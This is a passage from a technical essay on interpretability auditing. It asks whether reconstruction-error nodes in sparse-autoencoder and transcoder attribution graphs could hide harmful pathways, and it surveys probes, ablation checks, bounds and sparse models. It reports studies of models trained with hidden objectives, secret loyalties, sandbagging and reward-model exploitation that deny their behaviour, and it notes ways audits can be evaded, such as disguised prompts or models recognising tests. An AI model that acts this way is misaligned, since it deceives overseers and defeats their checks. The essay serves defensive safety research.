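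The researchers are unsure why the SAEs did badly. The dictionary may lack directions that matter. Alternatively, "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy category that depends on the values of whoever labelled the data, so that even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it. It would then be surprising, though, that a linear probe generalised so well. The comparison may also make the raw-activation probe look slightly better than it is, because SAE features had helped the team notice that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they removed this and other accidental clues before training either kind of probe.

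Other comparisons point mostly the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods didn't consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which ordinary linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, but they note an Anthropic study that found a slight advantage for SAE features in detecting biology-related misuse. These studies compare features with whole activations, so they can't distinguish information left in the SAE's error from information scattered across many features.

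### Traces of fine-tuning

Training one detector on the reconstruction and another on the error avoids that difficulty. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, did this to study the privacy question of whether someone with access to a model's activations can tell that a particular document was in its fine-tuning data.

In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detectors trained on the SAE's reconstruction did worse than those trained on the full activation. Detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. The error was also more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, which covered six architecture families.

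The paper reports that the pattern is not explained by simple differences between the fine-tuning documents and the others, such as document length, word choice or the length of the activation vectors. The result also disappeared when the labels were shuffled, as it should if the detectors had found a real difference.

This is the best evidence that an error can contain meaningful information that the features mostly lack. For an auditor, though, it shows only that the information is present. A model having seen a document is not in itself a hazard, except to privacy, and a detector can pick up a trace of training that has no effect on the model's output. The SAE error also comes from a whole activation, whereas the error in an attribution graph comes from an MLP's output.

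A plausible reason for the result is that fine-tuning changes the model in ways that a dictionary made beforehand has no features for. Prasanth (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, looked at the change itself. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two small matrices, A and B. Its contribution to the activation is

h(adapted) − h(base) = B A x

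Prasanth trained SAEs on these differences in Gemma 2 9B and found that they captured the differences better than SAEs made for the original model. This result comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher and needs confirmation. Kissane and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs usually transfer well between a base model and its chat version. Fine-tuning may mostly rearrange concepts the model already had and add a smaller number of new ones. An old dictionary reused on a newly fine-tuned model may miss the new concepts, which are often what an auditor wants to inspect.

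### Audits in which features exposed the problem

In some cases, dangerous behaviour has been fairly easy to find among the features. The evidence above does not mean that it tends to be hidden in the error.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the best-known example. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using methods that included analyzing SAE features, trying to elicit revealing answers in conversation and searching the training data. Smith and colleagues were disappointed with SAEs but identify this kind of exploratory work as a promising use for them.

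OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports a harmful tendency that arose as a side effect of training. Models that learn to give wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, can start to behave badly in many others. OpenAI traced this to a "misaligned persona" feature. Changing the feature changed the behaviour, so the feature helped control the problem as well as containing information about it.

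Later tests have been less encouraging. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

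The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. SAEs helped little on any type of target.

The SAEs helped little, but this does not show that the hidden behaviours were in the error. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often used a tool too little or could not tell its useful results from noise. Among the tools that use the whole activation, including the error, two beat ordinary conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours, but another, which translates intermediate activations into likely next tokens, helped as little as the SAEs did.

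The SAE tool collected the most active features on 50 general questions, then discarded any position where the features seemed to have no common theme, on the assumption that these positions were noise. This filter is reasonable for giving an agent readable output, but it would also tend to discard features that nobody can name, like the auditor's F, and positions the dictionary represents badly.

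AuditBench also found that models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned from examples of it. The model in the 2025 game had learned about the scoring flaws from such documents, which suggests caution about that earlier success. The documents could have given the model unusually clear concepts for a dictionary to find, although nobody has tested that explanation.

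A second auditing game gave mixed evidence on SAEs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which models deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. One team prepared five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the investigators. The other team, which had to tell them apart, classified only one model correctly at first, and two once the rules allowed it to train the models.

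The investigators tried SAEs only after the game, when everyone knew which models were which, and concluded that SAEs "showed promise". Taylor and colleagues add that this is not strong evidence that SAEs would have changed the result. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, it is much easier to find one that matches a known answer than to pick it out without knowing the answer.

A failed SAE audit is hard to interpret because the crucial information might have been in the error or in a feature that nobody noticed. A successful audit shows that the features carried enough of the behaviour to reveal it, which is all an auditor needs when looking for problems. But it doesn't show that the error carried nothing, so it gives limited support to an auditor who wants to clear a model after finding no problems in its features.

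### Harmful outputs and error nodes

The studies so far concern signs of harm, refusals and hidden tendencies, and none traces a harmful answer back through the error. Two 2026 papers come closer. In one of them, *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang report that, in a stress test, the part of an activation that an SAE leaves unexplained can still carry behaviour that researchers had suppressed by holding selected features fixed.

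The other paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), builds graphs of harmful answers. It compares the graphs for 30 harmless prompts with those for 30 attempts to get past the safeguards of Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta. The graphs use a transcoder for each layer and include error nodes.

Their method relied heavily on the error correction, which also had to stand in for token embeddings, attention outputs and the residual stream. With the errors added back, the version built from transcoders agreed with the original model on the most likely token 99.2% of the time, but the correction would produce a close match however poor the features were. Each transcoder had only 4,096 features, no more than the number of dimensions in the model's residual stream, whereas the Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna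 and Ameisen used had 40 times as many.

Four of the 30 attempts succeeded. In each, Wagle and colleagues removed the three features that seemed to matter most, and the model still gave the harmful answer. They infer that the behaviour was spread over many pathways instead of depending on a few features. They may be right, but the same result would be expected if the main route ran through the error nodes, or if the transcoders were too poor to identify the features that mattered. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and four cases is a very small sample.

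The claim that a naturally arising harmful pathway can run mainly through error nodes is still an inference from separate findings. SAE errors contain information about harmful requests and fine-tuning, and models rely on such errors for ordinary grammar, so harmful behaviour probably sometimes depends on them too.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the error contains no safety-relevant information, because researchers generally publish circuits they can read, and a path through unlabelled nodes makes a poor case study. To document a case, they would have to start from a harmful answer that a model gives without special training, then change the error while leaving the features alone. Researchers have done something similar for the choice between "go" and "goes". Probing and altering the error this way could become a step in a safety audit, but no one seems to have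 published the result of trying it on a harmful answer.

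## What checks could reveal or rule out a harmful pathway through the error?

An auditor can experiment on an error node without being able to interpret it. The most direct experiment is to remove the suspect feature F from the model twice, once letting the errors respond and once holding them fixed.

### Ablating the feature twice

The auditor picks a hazardous token and a prompt on which F is active, and records the token's logit, z. She then ablates F in the original model and lets everything after it run as normal, including attention, normalisation and every MLP. The drop in z is F's total effect on the logit for this prompt.

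For the second run, she computes each later MLP's output as the transcoder's prediction from the new input plus the error stored from the unmodified prompt. Attention and normalisation stay free, so the two runs differ only in whether the errors respond:

total effect = z(F on) − z(F off, errors free)

effect with errors fixed = z(F on) − z(F off, errors fixed)

error-mediated effect = total effect − effect with errors fixed

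For the invisible route in the earlier worked example, these values are 1.0, 0 and 1.0. The experiment is cleanest with per-layer transcoders, because F then writes to only one layer.

A large error-mediated effect shows that the graph omits at least one route that matters, but not necessarily that a hidden mechanism exists. For example, if the total effect is 0.5 and the effect with errors fixed is 1.5, the error-mediated effect is −1.0, but the errors may only be correcting a transcoder that exaggerates F's influence.

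The comparison is also useful when the total effect is zero. F might raise the hazardous logit by 0.8 through the errors and lower it by 0.8 through a visible refusal feature. Ablating F wouldn't change the logit on this prompt, but F could do harm on a prompt where the refusal feature doesn't respond.

As a cross-check, the auditor can run the reverse experiment, leaving F on but giving the errors the values they take when F is off. If z falls by about the same amount as before, the change in the errors is enough to produce the effect. The two experiments can give different results because the model is nonlinear, and a large difference suggests that the errors and the visible features act jointly.

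Ameisen and colleagues compared nearly the same pair of runs in their perturbation tests, but scored whole activations instead of one hazardous logit. They also point out that some interventions test very little. With attention frozen, a direct edge from one feature to another is almost certain to pass because the experiment measures the same linear effect used to build the graph, so only indirect effects can fail the test.

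### What a null result leaves open

If F has no measurable effect on 300 prompts drawn at random from real use, the auditor can be about 95% confident that F matters on fewer than 1% of such prompts, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. A service that handles ten million prompts a day could still receive nearly 100,000 a day on which F matters. F could also matter more often on attackers' prompts, because attackers don't choose them at random.

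She also learns little from clearing F about features that do the same job on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve.

An intervention can also miss a feature's effect if it is too weak. Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for which the model produces the acronym "NDAG". One feature promotes an A as the second letter of the model's continuation, "DAG". Reversing the sign of its activation had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear effect. An auditor who had only set the feature to zero might well have dismissed it. However, strong interventions can push the model into states it would never reach by itself.

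Other components can also hide an effect by compensating for it. Ameisen and colleagues note that initially inactive components may switch on and dampen an intervention's effect. It would help to measure the change a layer or two after F, before much of the model can respond, but F's effect on the final answer may not have formed by then.

Features that act in combination are harder to detect by removing features. If F and another feature, G, can each produce the hazardous output alone, removing only one leaves that output unchanged. Testing pairs quickly becomes impractical because the largest dictionary for Haiku has an average of 235 features active per token, which makes 27,495 pairs at a single position.

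Ablating a single component can also make it look more important than it is. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy circuit that combines its parts with XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Three of the parts carry x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the three parts together output x₂. Removing one copy makes the output wrong, even though the circuit still works with both removed. If an auditor ablates F and a hazardous logit rises, the ablation may likewise have broken a cancellation.

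An auditor who starts from a harmful concept and looks for the feature that represents it may also choose one that never activates when the concept is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model with known true features and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the closest direction. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 good matches never activated when the true feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE. Ablating such a feature on those inputs has no effect because it is already inactive.

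Some of these failures came from pairs of true features that point in opposite directions along one line. The encoder responds only to positive values, so an SAE feature that detects one member of the pair stays inactive for the other. In five such pairs, Bal could steer the model strongly through an SAE feature whose ablation had exactly zero effect. He also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a good match, and one of those was inert. Seven matches are far too few to estimate a rate for large models. An auditor should confirm that a feature is active before drawing any conclusion from ablating it.

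### Training the same probe three times

An auditor can use comparative probing to look for a harmful concept in the error before anyone has identified a feature to ablate. The auditor collects prompts that do and don't involve the concept, then trains the same kind of probe separately on the true activation, the reconstruction and the error. For error nodes in an attribution graph, these are the MLP's output, the transcoder's prediction and the difference between them.

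| Probe on true activation | Probe on reconstruction | Probe on error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Poor | The features carry the information |
| Accurate | Poor | Accurate | The information is mostly in the error |
| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | Both carry it |
| Accurate | Poor | Poor | The probe needs both parts together |

The third probe is the one that the earlier tests on harmful intent lacked.

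The auditor should judge a linear probe only by its accuracy on new prompts, because in 4,096 dimensions it can almost always fit a few hundred examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Training it on shuffled labels should bring that accuracy down to chance. She should also rescale every error to the same length. Dictionaries do badly on unusual text, so if her harmful prompts are more unusual than her harmless ones, a probe could tell them apart by the size of the error alone.

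If a probe finds information in the error, a researcher could test whether the model uses it by swapping the errors between matched harmful and harmless prompts, keeping the features fixed, and checking whether the answer changes.

A negative result is only weak evidence that a harmful pathway is absent. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether each step in a model's written reasoning was correct. On arithmetic problems, a linear probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, and a small neural network did no better. A classifier that used statistics from attribution graphs had an AUROC of 0.92. The probes used an average over all the tokens in a step, which may have obscured the evidence, but anyone relying on them would have concluded that the model's internal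 state contained almost no information about its mistakes.

### When error nodes dominate a graph

Those graph statistics include the influence of error nodes, so the study bears on whether heavy error influence could serve as a warning sign. Zhao and colleagues replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder and built a graph for each step of reasoning. They sorted the statistics into three groups:

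- global statistics, such as the number of nodes and the model's confidence in the next token;
- node statistics, such as how active the features are and how much influence the nodes have;
- topological statistics, such as how densely the nodes are connected.

The total and average influence of error nodes belong to the node statistics. To find out which group mattered most, Zhao and colleagues left out one at a time on the arithmetic problems:

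| Statistics used | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.925 | 37.1% |
| No global statistics | 0.896 | 44.5% |
| No node statistics | 0.883 | 49.1% |
| No topological statistics | 0.909 | 39.2% |

Removing the node statistics reduced performance the most, but that group also includes feature activations and a count of active features by layer. The paper gives no separate result for error influence, so its contribution is unknown. The measure's meaning is also slightly unclear, because Zhao and colleagues describe error nodes as the model's "direct pass-through states", which is not what the term normally means.

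The mistake examined most closely came from a visible feature. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), and it multiplied by 7 too early. Setting one "multiplication" feature to zero made the model add first and reach the right answer.

Even a good warning sign produces many false alarms when problems are rare. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and at the setting that caught 95% of those mistakes, about 3% of the flagged steps would have been real mistakes. The signs also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on GSM8K, a standard set of school math word problems, and one trained on GSM8K did worse than chance on logic problems. A threshold for error influence that works on ordinary chat may therefore fail on requests about chemistry.

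Ameisen and colleagues use completeness and replacement scores to flag prompts that their method handles badly. An auditor can go further and refuse to count a graph as evidence of safety if error nodes supply more than a set share of the influence on the hazardous token. She should choose that share before looking at the graphs so that she isn't tempted to adjust it to fit them.

Most current graphs would be inconclusive under any strict threshold. The better of the two graphs for the "telephone" prompt still left 39% of the influence untraced. The rule also needs a next step for inconclusive graphs, such as swapping the errors or training the dictionary on similar text. Otherwise an attacker could avoid scrutiny by writing prompts strange enough to make every graph inconclusive. A graph that passes the threshold doesn't clear F, since opposing contributions can cancel inside a small error.

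### Bounding the effect

An auditor can calculate how strongly an error node pushes a hazardous logit on a prompt she is testing. She doesn't know which direction the error vector will point on prompts she hasn't tested, but if she knows its maximum length, she may be able to put an upper bound on its effect.

Let e be the error vector at one node and g the gradient of the hazardous logit with respect to the MLP output at that node. To first order, adding the error changes the logit by

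g · e = ‖g‖ × ‖e‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A cosine is never larger than 1, so the change is at most ‖g‖ × ‖e‖.

With the largest dictionary for Haiku, the error is typically about 0.47 times as long as the signal, so a signal of length 10 would leave an error of length 4.7. If the gradient's length is 0.5, the error would add at most 4.7 × 0.5 ≈ 2.3 logits, which would raise the hazardous token's probability from 0.1% to about 1%.

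An error in a random direction would have a much smaller effect. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about 1/√4096 = 1/64, so the logit typically changes by 2.3 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.04. An increase of that size would raise a 0.1% chance to only 0.104%.

The smaller figure assumes that the error has no systematic relation to the hazardous output, which is the point in dispute. Training adjusts a model's components so that they affect its outputs, so if a harmful mechanism ends up in the error, its direction won't be random. To add a whole logit, the error needs a cosine of about 0.43, which is 27 times the typical random value. A learned mechanism could easily produce that alignment, though it would almost never occur by chance. A claim that the error cannot cause harm therefore has to hold in the worst case, where the error adds 2.3 logits.

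Even that bound has two gaps. First, it uses the gradient at one point, but the error is almost half as long as the signal, so the gradient could differ across it. A guarantee would need the largest gradient anywhere between the reconstruction and the true output. Second, the bound covers the effect of the error itself, not the effect of the change in the error when F is ablated. That change could be longer than the original error, so the auditor would have to measure or bound it separately.

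Adding layers widens the gap between the worst-case and random-error figures. Suppose a model has 17 MLP layers with the same error and gradient lengths at each. If every error pointed in the worst direction, the total at a single token position would be 17 × 2.3 ≈ 40 logits. That is enough to make almost any token nearly certain, so the worst-case bound is too loose to rule anything out. Random errors would partly cancel, and their total would grow only with the square root of the number of layers, to about 0.04 × √17 ≈ 0.15 logits.

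When the changes are too large for a first-order estimate, amplification across layers makes the worst case larger. If each layer could stretch the worst direction by a factor of 1.5, an early error might grow almost 58-fold over ten layers. Real errors probably never align with the worst direction at every layer, but an auditor who wants a guarantee has to prove that they don't.

### What compact proofs have achieved

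Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) faced this problem on a much smaller scale in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained model without running it on every possible input. An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof, because they can then treat whole groups of inputs alike. They have to assume the values that would hurt performance most for whatever the explanation leaves out, which they call "pessimal ablation".

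They studied transformers with a single attention head and no MLPs. Each received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The researchers worked out that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it. Averaged over 151 trained models, some of their proofs gave these results:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Computing operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.92% | 2^47 |
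| Use the model's division into three paths | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2^21 |

The first row is also the true accuracy, so the shortest proof here can't rule out a failure rate of almost 30%, even though the models fail on fewer than one input in a thousand. The guaranteed accuracy is lower because of small leftovers that no explanation covers. For example, Gross and colleagues found that the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention, contributes almost nothing to performance. Yet in proofs that simplified this path using only a singular value decomposition (a way of splitting a matrix into its main directions), the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%.

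"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle to such proofs. When nobody knows how the noise in different components combines, a proof has to assume the worst case, and the resulting error bound can grow quickly even if the actual noise is tiny. Error nodes pose the same problem across dozens of layers in a language model, and their errors are not small.

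An auditor could not rule out harmful outputs from a guarantee of average accuracy. This task has 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers, which could include all the dangerous outputs. The method does extend to any formally specified property, such as a limit on one token's logit, but "gives no dangerous help with chemistry" is not yet a formal specification.

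Later work has pursued the idea but has not overcome the obstacle for language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound. It also lists two follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025.

Hadad and colleagues take another approach. They use software that can verify a property for every point in a continuous region, instead of a sample of points. One of their guarantees looks close to what an auditor wants. Let C be a circuit and α the activations of everything outside it. For each reference input x, the guarantee requires that

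‖output of C on x with the rest set to α − output of the full model on x‖ ≤ δ

for every α that the model can produce on inputs from a chosen region. If an auditor could put the features in C and the errors outside it, this would prove that no error arising from that region could move the output by more than δ. To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network and give the pair to the verifier as a single network.

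So far they have done this for vision models that researchers commonly use to test verifiers. They report that even tiny changes to the input make circuits found by sampling unfaithful, which is a reason for caution about circuits that an auditor has tested on only a few prompts. Nobody seems to have applied the guarantee to error nodes. It might well fail there, because language models rely on SAE errors for ordinary grammar and so a small δ may not exist.

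### Can anyone certify that a path is absent?

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic defend partial graphs on different grounds. They use a graph to generate hypotheses, such as that feature A makes a token more likely by activating feature B, and then test them by intervening in the original model. They describe this validation as very coarse, partly because they usually perturbed several features at once. It is still a reasonable way to support claims that a mechanism exists, and they don't use it to claim more than that.

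Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a more ambitious goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The following month, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded to this kind of optimism in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that no current line of research, including interpretability, is likely to provide highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. He still thought interpretability was worth pursuing as one of several layers of defence.

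The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Detecting most problems would be a great achievement, but it would not certify that a given model has none. Nanda's argument is strongest against certification because, for example, error nodes could hide a harmful pathway.

An interpretability check that reduces the risk seems worth having even if it can't rule out a harmful pathway, because no other method can either. Behavioural tests cover only the prompts that somebody thought to try, and a model might behave well because it recognises a test. But researchers who rely on such a check can claim only that they would probably have found a harmful pathway, not that none exists. To support that claim, they need evidence about how often the check finds pathways that researchers have planted.

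The value of combining methods, as Nanda recommends, also depends on whether they miss different pathways. Suppose that graph inspection and behavioural testing each miss 20% of harmful pathways. If the misses are independent, 4% of harmful pathways escape both methods, compared with 20% if both miss the same ones. There is some reason to expect overlap, because strange or disguised prompts produce the most error nodes and behavioural tests are most likely to leave them out.

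## Can the error be made small enough, or removed altogether?

The worst-case bound on an error node's effect is proportional to the length of the error vector, so shortening the vector would tighten the bound. Some researchers have tried to do this with better dictionaries. Others describe the model with units that add up exactly to what it computes, which leaves no error node.

### Training on the right text

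A general-purpose SAE spends most of its features on patterns that are common in general text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 examples mostly from exam questions. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared the results with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance and had features for conditions such as infectious mononucleosis. The Gemma Scope features listed in the paper for comparison include one for the word "often" and one for the articles "a" and "an".

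O'Neill and colleagues also repeated Engels and colleagues' regressions. A linear function of the activation predicted the medical SAEs' errors less well than the general SAEs' errors, so the medical SAEs had probably learned much of the linear structure that the general ones missed. They describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. However, they report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, and they define it as a share of the activation's variance, not the error's. Taken literally, this means that the part of the error a linear correction can't remove was larger for the medical SAEs, even though their total error was smaller.

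A cheaper approach is to keep the old dictionary and train a second one on its error. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, added a small SAE with 1,024 features, about five of them active at a time, and summed the two outputs. These are their results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Text | Variance explained before | Variance explained after | Share of the error's variance removed |
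|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 34% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 26% |

These are large gains for so few features, but the error's length shrinks more slowly than its variance. On chemistry, the error vector became about 19% shorter. A 19% cut would lower the earlier worst-case figure from 2.3 logits to about 1.9.

Adding 1,024 new features directly to the old SAE explained just as much variance on the UN debates as boosting did, with slightly more features active. Fine-tuning the whole SAE explained 85.0% of that variance, but its score on general text fell from 71.9% to 51.5%. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) found that several SAEs, each trained on the error left by the previous ones, reconstructed activations better than one large SAE with the same total number of features.

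### Rare and unexpected hazards

The chemistry add-on barely changed the variance explained on general text, which was 71.7% with it and 71.9% without it. Koriagin and colleagues count this as an advantage because the add-on does no harm outside chemistry, but it also doesn't reduce the error there. An auditor worried about chemical synthesis could collect chemistry text and train an add-on for it. She could also combine several add-ons, since three at once worked nearly as well as one. She couldn't do this for a hazard she hasn't thought of or a disguise an attacker hasn't yet invented.

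Even within the right domain, a rare mechanism might get no feature. Koriagin and colleagues trained each add-on on a billion tokens. A mechanism active on one token in a million would appear about 1,000 times, and representing it would reduce the training loss very little.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features. The most common features were active on about 6% of examples and the rarest on about one in 300,000. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 features, enough to learn all of them. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. The recovered features were nearly all common ones, so an SAE can miss rare features even when it has room for every feature.

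None of these experiments used hazardous text. The closest evidence comes from Smith and colleagues, who fine-tuned an SAE on chat data and reduced its shortfall in detecting unfamiliar harmful requests by only about a fifth.

### Adding a linear path

Transcoders have a further difficulty that better text wouldn't solve. For inputs close to a given one, an MLP acts roughly like a matrix that responds to changes in a great many directions. A transcoder with 32 active features can respond in at most 32. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a "skip connection", a learned matrix that runs directly from input to output:

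T(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ + W_skip x

On Pythia-160M, with 32 active features, an ordinary transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23% and a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. The two transcoders' features were about equally interpretable. On Gemma 2 2B, a skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE on the MLP's output. Paulo and colleagues didn't report results for an ordinary transcoder on that model.

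The skip connection could make some hidden routes visible. In the earlier worked example, the transcoder missed the step by which feature f promoted a hazardous token. Because that step is linear, a skip matrix could learn it. Unlike a stored error, the matrix's output depends on its input, so a researcher can trace edges through it. The graph would then correctly show an edge of weight 1.0 from f to the hazardous token.

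The auditor would see that f affects the token but not why. For Gemma 2 2B, each layer's skip matrix has about 5.3 million entries, and Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting such matrices to future work. Any nonlinear response that the features miss would still go into the error.

### Modelling only what fine-tuning changed

The error can also shrink because the dictionary has less to explain. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, kept a base model's MLPs and trained transcoders to predict only how fine-tuning had changed them:

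MLP(fine-tuned) ≈ MLP(base) + transcoder

Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The transcoders needed an average of only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer and token, compared with 20 to 200 for dictionaries that explain everything. Without error correction, the best replacement model predicted a different most likely next token from the fine-tuned model 9.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the base model. Some of that improvement came from copying the fine-tuned model's attention layers and other weights, which alone reduced the rate to 28.5%.

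This would suit an auditor who suspects that fine-tuning has added a hidden behaviour. But the base model's MLPs still run without being broken into labelled features, so the method can't reveal a hazardous mechanism the base model already had. A path from a new feature to a harmful output could also pass through those MLPs.

### Using the model's own neurons

An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus any constant term, so a graph with neurons as its nodes needs no error nodes. Most researchers had avoided such graphs because neurons are polysemantic and the circuits seemed likely to be enormous.

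In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller circuits than expected in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes many neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's importance reduced them further. On the subject-verb agreement test from Marks and colleagues, about 200 neurons kept nearly all of the model's performance, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller, even though they could include error nodes.

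They then traced how the chat version of the model answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of group that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

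The other 234 neurons are the problem for an auditor, because somebody still has to explain what they do. They are better than an error node because they are visible and have known causes and effects, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The circuit also includes only neurons that account for at least 0.5% of the score being traced. If a hazardous route ran through 500 neurons that each contributed 0.1%, they would supply half the score, but none would appear in the circuit. Lowering the threshold would reveal them but make the graph much larger. The method also freezes attention patterns and part of each neuron's response, so its edges can mispredict the effects of an intervention even when there is no reconstruction error.

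### Training models with few connections

Neurons would be easier to understand if each had only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

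The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything outside it fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss. One circuit needed only 12 nodes and nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One of its neurons detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

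In another model, a circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. An auditor would want this kind of understanding, because it let the researchers foresee a failure on inputs outside the original task.

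A sparse model has no error nodes, but unexplained computation can remain in the parts that pruning removes or the explanation omits. The explanation of the bracket circuit covers six channels and leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Pruning stops at a target loss, normally 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. A component that matters on only a few examples could therefore be missing from the circuit.

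The bigger gap is between the sparse model and the one people use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues consider the method infeasible for frontier models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. A bridge is effectively an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, so it can have its own reconstruction error. In two small tests, edits to the sparse model had the intended effect on the dense one, though the effect was weaker in one test. The researchers suggest building bridged models for narrow areas such as refusal or deception.

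*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense model used as a control.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition applies to an ordinary trained model and splits up its weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a version of it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The method represents the weights W as a sum of components:

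W = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

Training optimizes for simple components that add up to W, with only a few needed on any one input. If the sum is exact, all the components together reproduce the original model on every input, whereas an error node gives an exact match only on the prompt it was computed from.

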